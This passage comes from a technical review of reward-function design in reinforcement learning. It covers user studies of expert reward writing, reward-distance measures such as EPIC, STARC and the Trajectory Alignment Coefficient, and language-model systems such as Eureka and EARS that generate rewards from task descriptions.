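These results mostly concern how well agents learn, rather than whether a reward function ranks trajectories correctly. This kind of overfitting mainly harms research. If a team tunes a reward function using its own algorithm, then uses that reward function to compare the algorithm with a rival, the rival is at a disadvantage. Booth and colleagues recommend defining two reward functions, one to state the problem and another to help the agent learn, with the second treated like any other setting of the algorithm.

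### Thirty experts and one small grid

Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people an hour to train the best Hungry-Thirsty agent they could, choosing the reward function, algorithm and settings themselves. Participants counted as experts if they had research experience with reinforcement learning or had passed a course that covered it in depth. Seventeen were doctoral students, 5 were research master's students and 7 were advanced undergraduates. The first 12 used a 6-by-6 grid and struggled, so the other 18 got a 4-by-4 grid.

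The researchers called a reward function valid for a layout if its best policy achieved the same true score as the best policy for [0, 0, 1, 1]. This is the weakest of the four standards in the first section, since it concerns only the top of the ranking. 83% of the participants wrote a reward function that was valid when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 47% did when the two were as far apart as possible. The participants knew that their reward function had to work for any layout, but they saw only one in each training run.

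Participants tried about four reward functions on average, and all but one participant added shaping. This was unnecessary, because every available algorithm could learn from the reward function [0, 0, 1, 1].

To look for overfitting, the researchers retrained agents on each participant's reward functions with three standard algorithms. They counted a participant as having overfitted if a reward function the participant had tried and dropped beat the submitted one, with at least one algorithm, by an average of at least four steps without hunger per episode. Of the 22 participants they could test, 15 met this condition. With one algorithm, a reward function that one participant had dropped produced about 28 such steps per episode, while the one that participant submitted produced 0.2.

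The test is generous. It doesn't check whether the submitted reward function worked better with the participant's own algorithm, so some of the 15 may simply have made a poor choice. The validity results don't have this weakness, because they don't depend on how well any agent learns.

### Why participant P25's agent would drink for ever

One participant, P25, submitted the rewards [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0]. P25 explained that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, so it got 1, and being both was worst, so it got −1. P25 considered being hungry but not thirsty (0.3) better than being thirsty but not hungry (−0.35). This is a reasonable ranking of individual states, since an agent that isn't thirsty is ready to eat.

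An agent that stands at the water and drinks on every step is always hungry but never thirsty, so it earns a reward of 0.3 per step, or 60 over an episode. It could instead set out for the food, which is nine steps away in the hardest layout of the small grid, and with luck it would not get thirsty on the way.

| Stage | Steps | Rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking to the food | 9 | 9 × 0.3 | 2.7 |
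| Eating until thirst returns, on average | 10 | 9 × 1.0 − 0.35 | 8.65 |
| Walking back, hungry and thirsty | 9 | 9 × (−1.0) | −9 |
| **Whole trip** | **28** | | **2.35** |
| Drinking for the same time | 28 | 28 × 0.3 | 8.4 |

The agent has only a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of arriving before it gets thirsty, and even then the trip earns much less than staying at the water. The policy that earns the most reward is to drink forever, which leaves the agent hungry on all 200 steps and gives it the lowest possible true score.

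Changing the 0.3 to 0 would not be enough. Drinking would then earn 0, but the lucky trip would still earn less, at 8.65 − 9 = −0.35. The agent incurs the penalty for being hungry and thirsty on every step of the way back, even though the penalty looks harmless as a description of a bad state. Another participant, P23, saw both problems and remarked that with these rewards the agent would "rather accumulate positive rewards at the water" than look for food. Yet P23's own reward function, [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], also keeps the agent from eating when the food is far away.

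Booth and colleagues identify this way of thinking as the main cause of the invalid reward functions. In their notes from the sessions, 83% of the experts at some point set rewards by judging how good each state was, while only 30% mentioned that rewards add up or that the agent might visit some states more often than others. But the agent receives a state's reward again on every step it spends there. The driving rewards have the same flaw. A designer who gives 5 points for good speed and −10 for a crash may intend the crash to count twice as much, but the car receives the 5 points ten times a second and loses the 10 only once.

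Judging states one at a time doesn't always lead to an invalid reward function. About 25 of the 30 experts judged states this way, and 16 of the 30 wrote reward functions that were invalid in the hardest layout, so at least nine of those 25 wrote valid ones. Scores for states can also legitimately serve as potentials in safe shaping. If P25 had used the four numbers that way, the agent would have earned nothing by standing at the water.

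The study covers one small game with a known true score, and its participants had an hour. Professionals usually have much longer, but they rarely have a true score to check their work against, and few real tasks are this simple. Muslimani and colleagues later used the same game to test their alignment score, which the next section describes.

### Goals and rewards among people without AI expertise

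Given how badly experts do, people with no training might do even worse, and might find it easier to state a goal than to write a reward function. *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) tested whether stating a goal is easier, with people recruited online, most of whom had never taken a course in AI.

Participants watched a short video of a robot moving a suitcase, a robot arm stacking blocks, or a self-driving car picking up a passenger and charging its battery. They then wrote a specification meant to produce the same behaviour. For a goal, they ticked the facts that should be true at the end. For a reward function, they filled in a table of scores for taking certain actions while certain facts were true, such as 50 points for ending the task while holding the suitcase. A reward function was correct if the best behaviour under it matched the video. The researchers also ran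 two variants of this task and asked a separate group to pick the video that fitted a given specification.

| Task | Answers of each kind | Correct with goals | Correct with rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a specification | 45 from 15 people | 18% | 47% |
| Same, with videos that also show when facts stop being true | 15 from 5 people | 73% | 67% |
| Same, with scores for facts only, in one setting | 15 from 15 people | 67% | 67% |
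| Picking the matching video | 45 from 15 people | 93% | 91% |

The figure for goals in the first row is low because many participants listed things that happened along the way, such as the robot holding the suitcase, although it had put the suitcase down by the end. A goal that requires the robot to be holding the suitcase and also to have put it down is impossible to achieve. Once the videos showed which facts had stopped being true, most of the difference disappeared. Rani and colleagues conclude that people without AI expertise are about as good at writing rewards as at writing goals. In the main study, however, rewards took an average of 149 seconds to write, compared with 82 for goals, and 87% of participants found goals easier.

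This is consistent with the results for experts. The study found that people were equally good at two ways of stating an objective, but they may have been poor at both. The tasks were also easier in the ways that had caused the experts trouble. They were deterministic, and each reward function had to work in only one setting, whereas the Hungry-Thirsty rewards had to work for every placement of food and water. Most importantly, the agents could not get stuck in loops, so a reward that would be harmful if collected repeatedly, like P25's 0.3 for not being thirsty, could do far less damage.

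Both studies report that 47% of reward functions were correct, but the figure for experts is from the hardest layout, and the figure for people without training is for copying one demonstrated behaviour. Nobody has yet given the two groups the same task, so the safest reading for now is that people without training can write down scores for a short task that ends, and that everyone starts to have difficulty when an agent can choose how often to collect those scores.

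## Measuring how closely a reward function agrees with a person, 2021 to 2026

The audits' checks mostly give a yes or no answer. A designer choosing between two imperfect reward functions, or checking whether a change has helped, needs to know how far each one departs from what the stakeholder wants. The usual method is to train an agent on each and watch what it does. This takes a lot of computing, and it doesn't show whether a bad result comes from the reward function or the training. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) add in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that a good result can also mislead, because a reward function that ranks the best outcome correctly may misrank the others, and the error stays hidden until the best outcome becomes unreachable.

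### Distances between two reward functions

Gleave and colleagues proposed comparing reward functions directly, without training anything. Subtracting one function's rewards from the other's would not work, because shaping and rescaling can make two functions look very different even though they rank every trajectory alike. Their measure, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), first converts each function to a standard form:

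C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The step leads from state s to s′ by action a. The capitals S, S′ and A stand for randomly drawn states and actions, and E is the average over those draws. A high potential at s lowers the reward for every step out of s by the same amount, so subtracting the average reward for leaving s cancels it. The term for s′ cancels the potential at s′ in the same way, and the last term removes any constant. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standardised functions over a sample of steps. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent functions, 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposites. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains that measures of this kind are pseudometrics, which, unlike true metrics, can be 0 for two functions with different reward values.

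Gleave and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance limits how much true return an agent can lose by optimising the wrong function, even in an untested environment. The proof requires the sample used to measure the distance to cover the steps that the best policies take. They built a reward function for a maze task, called Mirage, that matches the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot, which it rewards more than the goal. When the sample came from random movement, Mirage's distance from the true reward was 0.017, compared with 0.069 for a reward learned from comparisons. Yet agents trained on Mirage had an average true return of −30.4, against −5.6 for the learned reward and −5.2 for the true one. Adding an expert's movements, which often led past the maze's wall, raised Mirage's distance to 0.397.

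EPIC pairs states at random, so it also compares rewards for impossible steps. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. No such step appears in the training data, so a learned reward function's output for it is arbitrary. The paper's distance, DARD, uses a model of the environment to draw next states that are possible or nearly so. In simulated navigation and robot-arm tasks, DARD predicted the performance of agents trained on learned rewards better than EPIC did.

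Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, defined a family of distances that are 0 exactly when two reward functions rank all policies alike in a given environment. A small distance guarantees a small worst-case loss from optimising the wrong function, while a large one guarantees that some change of policy would look like an improvement under one function but cause a large loss under the other. Any other distance with both properties differs from a STARC distance by at most constant factors. *STARC* also compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments to see how well each distance tracked the return lost by optimising the wrong function.

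| Distance | What it ignores | Steps it evaluates | Correlation with lost return |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | Shaping and scale | Any state to any other | 0.778 |
| DARD | Shaping and scale | Mostly possible ones | 0.782 |
| STARC | Shaping, scale and how a reward is split among chance outcomes | Those the environment produces | 0.856 |

STARC ignores how a reward function divides reward among the possible outcomes of a step if the expected reward stays the same, but this division matters to a stakeholder who ranks trajectories. Suppose a step leads to one of two states with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for either state, and another gives 2 for the first and 0 for the second. Every policy has the same expected return under both functions, so the STARC distance between them is 0. But the first function ranks the two possible trajectories equally, while the second ranks the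 one that reaches the first state higher.

STARC also measures losses relative to the full range of returns. In the driving example, a stakeholder whose crash return is −1,000 loses 91 points by taking the drive with a 10% crash risk instead of staying parked. This loss is only 9% of the 1,010 between a crash and a safe arrival, although few people would call the mistake small.

These distances are hard to use in reward design mainly because they compare a reward function with the true one, which Gleave and colleagues acknowledge is rarely available outside benchmarks. They suggest that designers could instead group rewards learned by different methods and put more trust in larger groups. But methods that learn from the same data can share a flaw. If no clip shows the spoon behind the person's head, several learned rewards may all be wrong about that case.

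### Counting agreements with a person's ranking

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC), which Muslimani and colleagues introduced in 2025, replaces the true reward with a person's judgements. The person compares pairs of trajectories or lotteries, and the designer works out how the reward function ranks the same pairs. The person need not compare every possible pair, but the judgements must not run in circles. The score is a version of Kendall's tau that corrects for ties:

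TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X₀ is the number of pairs that only the reward function ties, and Y₀ is the number that only the person ties. Without ties, the score is the share of pairs that agree minus the share that disagree, so a score of 0.8 means that 90% of the pairs agree.

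The driving example has four items: the safe arrival, the parked car, the crash and the drive with a 10% crash risk. They form six pairs. With a crash return of −50, the reward function orders five pairs the same way as the stakeholder and reverses one, the risky drive against the parked car. The score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. The table shows results for other crash returns.

| Return of a crash | Agree | Disagree | Tied by the reward only | TAC |
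|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| −50 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| −90 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.91 |
| −1,000 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| −100,000 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A crash return of −1 makes far riskier drives acceptable than −50 does, but the scores are equal because only one pair tests the attitude to risk. The last two rows are also indistinguishable unless the stakeholder judges a rarer danger too, such as a drive with a 0.5% crash risk. The expected return of that drive is 4.95 with the crash return in the first of these two rows and −490 with the one in the second, so only the first ranks it above staying parked.

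### Choosing between finished reward functions

Muslimani and colleagues first tested whether the score helps people choose reward functions. Eleven reinforcement learning practitioners repeatedly chose between two reward functions for Hungry-Thirsty, the grid game from the previous section. In all three conditions they saw the reward functions and a ranking of 12 trajectories. In the second they also saw each function's TAC, and in the third they saw both the TAC and a plot of the disagreements. A choice counted as a success if agents trained on the chosen function did better than agents trained on the other.

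Participants succeeded 65% of the time without the score, 93% with it, and 95% with both the score and the plot. They reported less mental effort with the score, rating it 1.96 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 3.19 without it. Three people made no mistakes even without the score, while six spent longer without it and still chose worse.

The experiment shows that practitioners can use a reliable score, but the choice was fairly easy. In many pairs, one reward function produced agents that were free of hunger for 30 to 50 steps per episode, while the other produced agents that were free of hunger for only one or two. The "expert" ranking came from the game's true score, so nobody had to judge a trajectory, and the recorded times don't include any time for ranking.

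That work grows with the number of trajectories. To find out how many are enough, the researchers scored 54 reward functions using 1,200 trajectories, then again using small subsets. Scores from 12 trajectories had an average rank correlation of 0.83 with scores from the full set, with a standard deviation of 0.105 across 50 subsets. The correlation rose to 0.93 with 25 trajectories and 0.98 with 100. Twelve trajectories are usually enough to tell good reward functions from bad ones in this game.

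The small and large sets came from the same source, agents at various stages of training, so the high correlation provides little evidence about behaviour that those agents rarely produce. The researchers recommend using different kinds of trajectories, because a set from one part of the environment can miss disagreement elsewhere.

### Tuning eight weights for a lunar lander

Choosing between finished reward functions is easier than writing one. In 2026, Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to set all eight weights of a reward function for Lunar Lander, a simulation of landing a craft between two flags. The terms covered distance to the pad, speed, tilt, leg contact, use of each of the two engines, crashes and safe landings. One of the researchers acted as the expert and judged 148 pairs of video clips; participants saw 15 of these pairs. All participants saw the returns that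 their weights gave the clips, and six also saw the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC).

Agents trained on the final weights landed on the pad in 63% of episodes for the group with the score and 20% for the group without it. The difference is significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.042) but not in a two-sided test (p = 0.083). The 20% came entirely from one participant, whose agents landed 99% of the time, while the other four participants' agents never landed on the pad.

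The individual results also show how well the score predicts success.

| Group | TAC of the final weights | Landing success |
|---|---|---|
| Without the score | 0.24 | 0% |
| Without the score | 0.41 | 0% |
| Without the score | 0.61 | 0% |
| Without the score | 0.64 | 99% |
| Without the score | 0.68 | 0% |
| With the score | 0.42 | 0% |
| With the score | 0.62 | 100% |
| With the score | 0.73 | 17% |
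| With the score | 0.75 | 60% |
| With the score | 0.76 | 100% |
| With the score | 0.81 | 99% |

All four reward functions with scores of 0.61 or less failed completely, and all four with scores of 0.73 or more succeeded at least sometimes. Between 0.61 and 0.73, the score predicted success poorly. Applying the TAC formula to the two right-hand columns gives a rank agreement of 0.51.

The functions that scored 0.68 and 0.62 both gave 10 for a safe landing and −10 for a crash, and they gave distance the same weight. But the function that scored 0.68 also subtracted 0.1 per engine for each step that engine ran. A hundred steps with one engine on would cancel the reward for landing, which may explain why this function's agents never reached the pad.

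The function that scored 0.73 rewarded only safe landings. Agents trained with it may have failed because a safe landing away from the pad earned as much reward as one on it, or because they rarely landed safely and so had little to learn from. TAC measures how well a reward function captures the task, so a function with a high score can still be hard to learn from.

### Letting an algorithm raise the score

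Tuning by hand remained slow. Participants adjusted their weights 44 times on average with the score and 49.6 times without it. The researchers therefore looked for a way to learn the weights from the comparisons by maximising TAC. A learning algorithm can't easily do this directly, because a small change in a weight usually flips no pair and so leaves the score where it was. Soft-TAC replaces the jump from −1 to 1 with a smooth curve, the hyperbolic tangent. Its loss is

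1 − average of [y × tanh(α(G(τ₁) − G(τ₂)))]

where y is again 1 or −1, depending on which trajectory the person prefers, and 0 for a tie. As α grows, the curve becomes steeper and, if there are no ties, the average approaches TAC.

The shape of the curve determines how strongly each comparison pushes the two returns apart. The table compares Soft-TAC with cross-entropy, the standard loss for learning from comparisons.

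| Return of the preferred trajectory minus the other's | Push under Soft-TAC (α = 1) | Push under cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| −3 | 0.01 | 0.95 |

Cross-entropy gives the most weight to pairs that the reward function gets badly wrong. Soft-TAC gives those pairs almost no weight and concentrates on pairs the reward function scores almost equally. This is useful if the badly wrong pairs are labelling mistakes, or depend on something the reward terms don't measure. If the labels are right, training may make little use of the comparisons that reveal a serious error.

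### Two guarantees and their conditions

Muslimani and colleagues proved two theorems about Soft-TAC, both in the limit as α goes to infinity. The first assumes that the labels contain no errors or cycles, and that some available reward function agrees with all of them. A reward function then minimises the loss if and only if it is human-aligned in the finite sense of the first section, meaning that it ranks every pair in the data as the person does. This is because each pair ranked correctly adds 0 to the loss and each pair ranked wrongly adds 2, so only a function that ranks no pairs wrongly reaches 0.

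The second theorem allows for wrong labels. Suppose the label of each pair is wrong with some probability η, which may differ between pairs but always stays below one half. If ℓ is a pair's loss under the correct label, its loss under the wrong one is 2 − ℓ, so on average it is

(1 − η)ℓ + η(2 − ℓ) = 2η + (1 − 2η)ℓ

With η = 0.3, a correctly ranked pair has an average loss of 0.6 and a wrongly ranked one has an average loss of 1.4. Ranking the pair correctly still gives a lower loss, so noise doesn't change which reward function is best. Cross-entropy has no such guarantee. The theorem assumes that at least one available reward function fits all the correct labels, and it applies to the average over all possible data, not to a particular sample. It also doesn't cover mistakes that most people make, such as preferring a robot hand that only appears to grasp an object.

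The experiments used α = 1, a value at which the first guarantee can fail. For example, a reward function that ranks ten out of ten comparisons correctly, each by a margin of 0.1, has a loss of 0.90. One that ranks nine correctly and one wrongly, each by a margin of 3, has a loss of 0.20. Multiplying the first function's rewards by 100 would bring its loss close to 0 without changing its ranking, but the researchers limited the size of the weights.

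### From the lander to Gran Turismo

In Lunar Lander, the researchers learned the eight weights from all 148 comparisons. Agents landed on the pad 72% of the time with Soft-TAC and 60% with cross-entropy, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.63). With the simulation's default reward function, they landed on the pad 100% of the time. Every failure with cross-entropy was a crash, while about 37% of failures with Soft-TAC were crashes and the rest were safe landings in the wrong place.

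They also tested the method in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, on the 13.6-kilometre Sarthe circuit with 552 cars. To learn a fast driving style, they adjusted only the weight for progress along the track. A program labelled the 1,429 comparisons by lap time.

| Reward | Weight for progress | Average of best lap times | Unfinished laps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-TAC | about 7 | 270.0 seconds | 2 |
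| Cross-entropy | about 0.5 | 277.5 seconds | 38 |
| Default | 1 | 275.7 seconds | 18 |

The researchers attribute the low cross-entropy weight to comparisons that the reward function ranked wrongly. These comparisons lowered the weight about as much as the others raised it.

For aggressive and timid driving styles, people ranked 79 recorded races, which gave 118 comparisons. Soft-TAC learned weights further from the default than cross-entropy did, and its agents behaved more distinctly. The timid agents overtook, collided and left the track less often. The aggressive agents collided and left the track more often, but they tried to overtake about as often and did not finish in worse positions. Their learned reward had reduced the collision penalty to about zero. The study counts the extra collisions as success, though a stakeholder who wanted bold overtaking might see them as a side effect.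 Each result in the game comes from three training runs, too few for a statistical test.

### When a score of 0.96 hides the worst outcome

TAC gives every pair the same weight. The reward function described in an earlier section ranks trajectories perfectly, except that it puts the worst one first. With 100 trajectories, it gets 99 of the 4,950 pairs wrong, so its score is (4,851 − 99)/4,950, or 0.96. That is higher than any participant achieved in the lander study, yet an agent that can choose freely among the trajectories will choose the worst. A function that puts the best trajectory first and reverses the order of the other 99 scores −0.96, even though it would lead the same agent to choose the best trajectory.

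The second function's low score is still a fair warning for an agent that is learning, or that can't reach the best trajectory.

The problem is harder to see in a sample. If the stakeholder ranks 12 randomly chosen trajectories out of the 100, the worst one is left out 88% of the time, and the first function then gets a perfect score of 1. The other 12% of the time, it scores 0.67.

The score also doesn't reflect how serious a mistake is. When both clips in a pair showed failures, the lander expert preferred a quick crash to hovering before an inevitable crash, because hovering uses fuel. Ranking those two crashes correctly raises the score as much as ranking a landing above a crash. Weighting pairs by importance would help, but the stakeholder would then have to say how much worse one outcome is than another, which simple comparisons don't require.

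A designer can instead choose comparisons that target a particular danger. Lotteries with different crash risks test whether the reward function gives crashes the right weight. Trajectories from an agent trained on the candidate reward show which behaviour scores highly under it, and comparing them with ordinary behaviour tests the top of the ranking. In the example of 100 trajectories, one such comparison would expose the error. However, this again requires training an agent, and a stronger agent may later find something that the first one missed. As Gleave and colleagues point out about Mirage, a method that only observes a reward function's outputs cannot predict the reward on steps that the test never visits.

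A perfect score therefore shows that the reward function agrees with the person only on the pairs they judged, and only if those judgements reflect what they really want. A lower score gives the designer more definite information, because at least one pair must be tied or in the wrong order. In the 2025 study, most participants liked the version with the plot best, and one said it showed exactly which trajectories were out of place.

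## Asking language models to write reward functions from a task description, 2023 to 2026

Most stakeholders would find it easier to describe what they want in a few sentences than to set weights or compare hundreds of clips. Since 2023, researchers have asked language models to turn such descriptions into reward functions. The models can usually write code that runs, but each description fits many reward functions, and these can rank the same trajectories differently.

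### What a sentence leaves open

Suppose a passenger tells a self-driving car, "Drive me there quickly and safely." The car can go through the city in 20 minutes, braking hard once, or take the ring road in 25 minutes without braking hard. Both reward functions in this table penalise delay and danger, so both fit the request.

| Trip | −1 per minute, −3 per hard stop | −1 per minute, −10 per hard stop |
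|---|---|---|
| City (20 minutes, one hard stop) | −23 | −30 |
| Ring road (25 minutes, no hard stops) | −25 | −25 |

The two functions rank the city trip and the ring road in opposite orders. The order changes at a penalty of 5 points per hard stop, equal to the penalty for five minutes of delay. Nothing in the request indicates whether this passenger would accept more or less delay than that to avoid a hard stop.

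The word "safely" also doesn't specify what to measure. Suppose the car follows a lorry too closely for three minutes on the ring road. If the designer applies the same weight of −10 to each minute of close following instead of each hard stop, the ring road trip's return falls to −55 and the city trip's rises to −20, so the city trip now ranks higher.

Passengers also leave out whatever seems too obvious to mention, such as keeping off the pavement. A human driver fills this in from common knowledge. Language models learn from so much human writing that they can often do the same, and one might well have added the lava penalty that Alice forgot earlier. But they can't work out from common knowledge how many minutes a particular passenger would give up to avoid a hard stop.

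A request can also affect people it doesn't mention. Language models can write rewards that adjust the allocation of limited public health resources to match health workers' preferences. Verma, Boehmer and colleagues (2025) warn in *Balancing Act* that changing the reward can affect subpopulations very differently. If a programme can make 100 calls a week and a health worker asks it to favour older patients, other patients will get fewer calls, but the request doesn't specify which ones.

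### Four systems from 2023

Early systems differed in how much of the reward design they left to the language model. Minae Kwon and colleagues used the model to judge behaviour, in experiments that included bargaining games. A user described the desired behaviour or gave a few examples. After each game, the researchers gave the model a summary of what had happened and asked whether it matched what the user wanted. The model's answer served as the reward, in place of a written formula.

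In *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, the language model instead set the parameters of reward terms that people had already programmed, so the reward could contain only quantities those people had chosen. A fast optimiser then found robot movements with high reward, and a user could watch the result immediately and ask for corrections.

Text2Reward, from Tianbao Xie and colleagues, gave a language model a goal and a compact Python description of the environment, and had it write the whole reward function as code. People could watch the trained robot and comment, and the model would revise the code.

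The fourth system, Eureka, replaced most of this human feedback with an automatic search. It gave GPT-4 the environment's source code and a short description of the task, then repeated four steps:

1. GPT-4 writes a batch of candidate reward functions.
2. A learning algorithm trains an agent on each one.
3. A program scores every agent with a success measure that people have supplied, such as how far a robot has run.
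4. GPT-4 receives the best candidate, with a record of how its terms and the success score changed during training, and writes the next batch.

A search with five rounds of 16 candidate reward functions required training 80 agents. Eureka's reward functions beat expert-written ones on 83% of 29 simulated tasks, but Eureka selected its candidates using the same success measure that decided this comparison. If the measure for running is distance covered, a reward function that makes a robot hop backwards at high speed can win the search, even if the person who wrote "make the robot run" wanted something else.

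*Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (Qian, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) treats Eureka as one case of an older formulation of reward design, in which a fitness function scores policies and the designer looks for the reward function that yields the highest-scoring policy after training. In that formulation, the fitness function already defines which policies are best, and the reward function is used to help an agent find one. Eureka's results are therefore good evidence that language models can write rewards that agents learn well from, but much weaker evidence that the models can work out a preference ordering from words.

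Eureka could also use a person's written comments about the trained agents instead of a success measure. This brings the stakeholder's judgement back in, but the person can comment only on behaviour an agent has already learned, and each revision requires more training.

### Filling the gaps with other information

Later systems have tried to supply what the description lacks. When a user's description and an expert's success measure don't match, *Boosting Universal LLM Reward Design through Heuristic Reward Observation Space Evolution* (2025) reconciles them before searching for a reward function. For a new task without a success measure, a language model can write one from templates and the user's description. This saves an expert's time, but if the user wrote only "quickly and safely", the model still has to choose how to weigh speed against safety, though now when writing the measure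 instead of the reward.

Demonstrations can supply information that the task description leaves out. *LLMs help robots understand vague instructions and focus on key details* (Shipps, 2026) describes Masked IRL, a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. One language model uses demonstrations to expand an ambiguous instruction, and another picks out the details that should influence the robot's movements. If someone asks a robot to bring a cup "carefully" and always moves its arm around a laptop when demonstrating, the demonstrations suggest that "carefully" includes avoiding the laptop.

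Qian and colleagues address a different limitation, which is that a reward function may be unable to express a description even when the description is clear. People often describe long tasks as a series of subtasks, with wishes about their order and about how to carry out each one. Their method, Language to Hierarchical Rewards, therefore has a language model write two functions:

- r_H(o⁻, s, o) rewards the choice of subtask o in state s, given that the previous subtask was o⁻.
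- r_L(s, o, a) rewards action a in state s while the agent is working on subtask o.

If the state doesn't record a delivery van's load, the van needs the second function to drive gently with eggs on board and quickly when empty. The same acceleration on the same stretch of road should earn less reward during "deliver the eggs" than during "return to the depot". The first function can solve the earlier example of the two narrow stretches of road by giving a reward of 1 whenever the car repeats its previous choice, with "keep left" and "keep right" as the subtasks.

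Qian and colleagues prove that such pairs of functions can express strictly more than an ordinary reward function of states and actions, because they record the current subtask and the one before it, much as a reward machine records selected events. A preference that depends on an earlier subtask would need more memory. In their experiments, some of which involved human participants, agents trained this way completed their tasks and followed the descriptions better than agents trained on ordinary rewards.

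This method also takes only part of the specification from language. It starts with rewards for the overall task and for completing each subtask, and the language model adds terms for how the person wants the work done. Unlike Eureka, the method doesn't use the fitness function while designing the reward.

### Three levels of description

To measure how much of a preference ordering a task description can convey, researchers need to remove other sources of information. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) therefore asked a language model to write a reward function without a success measure, trial runs or demonstrations. They used Gemini 3 throughout.

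The three tasks are the pandemic, glucose and traffic simulations from Pan and colleagues' experiments on misspecified rewards. Each task has two target reward functions, which stand in for two stakeholders with different wishes. The model always received a short statement of the task and a description of everything the agent could observe. It then got one of three levels of information about the target:

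- No description of the target at all.
- A realistic description, of the kind a careful stakeholder might write. To produce it, another language model read a summary of the target and filled in a template about what the agent should achieve, what it should avoid and how it should trade these off.
- A detailed description, which the researchers call privileged. Another language model saw the target's code and explained it in words, including exchange rates between the terms.

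For the pandemic target with a political cost, the realistic description includes the instruction to "only use strict measures if the critical cases are becoming significant". The detailed description specifies that an extra 1% of the population in critical condition is as bad as the highest level of restrictions, a figure few stakeholders could give without help.

The researchers scored each function by its TAC with the target (explained in the previous section), using 500 trajectories. The table shows averages over three runs. The last column is for EARS, a method explained below in which the model judges pairs of outcomes instead of writing the function.

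| Target | Model writes the function, realistic description | Model writes the function, detailed description | EARS, detailed description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic, with political cost | below 0 | below 0 | 0.32 |
| Pandemic, without political cost | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Glucose, lowest health risk | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Glucose, lowest cost | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Traffic, speed with safe gaps and smooth driving | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
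| Traffic, average speed only | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Without ties, a score of 0.21 means agreement on about 60% of pairs. With the detailed description, scores were below 0.25 for three of the six targets. They were also lower than with the realistic description for three of the five targets that have scores for both, although most of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs. For the health target in the glucose task, a model given no description of the target scored 0.16, nearly as high as one given the detailed description.

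Descriptions worked best for the average-speed target, which has a single term and so involves no trade-offs. A description can convey it completely, and the detailed one led to a perfect score. Even without a description, the model scored 0.67. However, this target is the faulty proxy from the earlier motorway example, which made cars wait on the ramp, so a perfect score means that the model reproduced the requested target along with its fault.

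### What the detailed descriptions left out

The detailed descriptions gave exchange rates between terms but often omitted how the target calculated those terms. In the glucose task, the detailed description mentions a non-linear penalty for leaving the "target range" but gives neither the range nor the formula. The penalty is zero at a blood glucose level of about 139 milligrams per decilitre. It is 3.5 points per step at a steady 180 and 5.7 at a steady 100, so the target ranks 180 above 100. In the realistic description, the goal is to keep glucose at levels like those a healthy pancreas would maintain, which many readers would take to favour 100. A model that favours 100 gets this comparison wrong, however well it weighs glucose against insulin.

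The pandemic description has a similar gap. It includes a penalty for tightening restrictions while infections are "negligible or very low", but doesn't define that level. In the target, the penalty applies when less than 0.5% of the population is infected, critically ill or dead. It falls from 10 points at 0%, equal to the penalty for 100 days under the strictest restrictions, to zero at 0.5%. A 1% threshold would also fit the description. With that threshold and the same formula, the penalty for tightening at 0.5% would be 2.5 points, equal to 25 days under the strictest restrictions.

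The size of a penalty can matter just as much. The glucose description calls for "a very large negative penalty" if the patient dies. The target function subtracts 10 trillion points, but a writer might consider 10,000 very large. Over the simulation's 5,760 steps, a patient who survives with a steady glucose level of 180 accumulates a penalty of about 20,000, so a function with a death penalty of 10,000 would rank dying at the start above surviving. The driving audits found the same kind of mistake.

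### How EARS sets the weights

The same researchers propose Experience-Free Autonomous Reward Specification (EARS), which separates the choice of reward terms from the choice of weights. The next section describes a formal process from Shi and Knox that has the same aim and also separates the two.

In the first stage, one copy of the language model plays the stakeholder and another plays a facilitator. Following a fixed sequence of prompts, they list possible objectives, drop those that the agent's observations cannot measure, and write a short Python function to compute a reward term for each of the rest. In the pandemic task, the terms might be the share of people in critical condition, the level of restrictions and the hospital capacity. The models also estimate the lowest and highest total each term could reach over a whole trajectory. If a term lies between 0 and 1 on each of 192 steps,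 its total lies between 0 and 192. If a term records an event that can happen only once, such as a failure, its total lies between 0 and 1.

In the second stage, the method generates made-up trajectories, each of which is a list of totals, one per term, drawn at random from the estimated ranges. A person or a language model then compares two of these lists, which differ in at most two terms to keep the comparison simple.

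The method chooses pairs of outcomes whose ranking is most uncertain given the answers so far. Suppose those answers imply that a day with 1% of the population in critical condition is as bad as somewhere between 0.1 and 10 days of full lockdown. Outcome A has 10 extra days with 1% in critical condition, and outcome B has 20 extra days of full lockdown. A stakeholder who considers one such critical day as bad as 1 day of lockdown would choose A, and one who considers it as bad as 5 days would choose B. If the stakeholder chooses B, the value must be above 2 days, and the next pair can test a value between 2 and 10.

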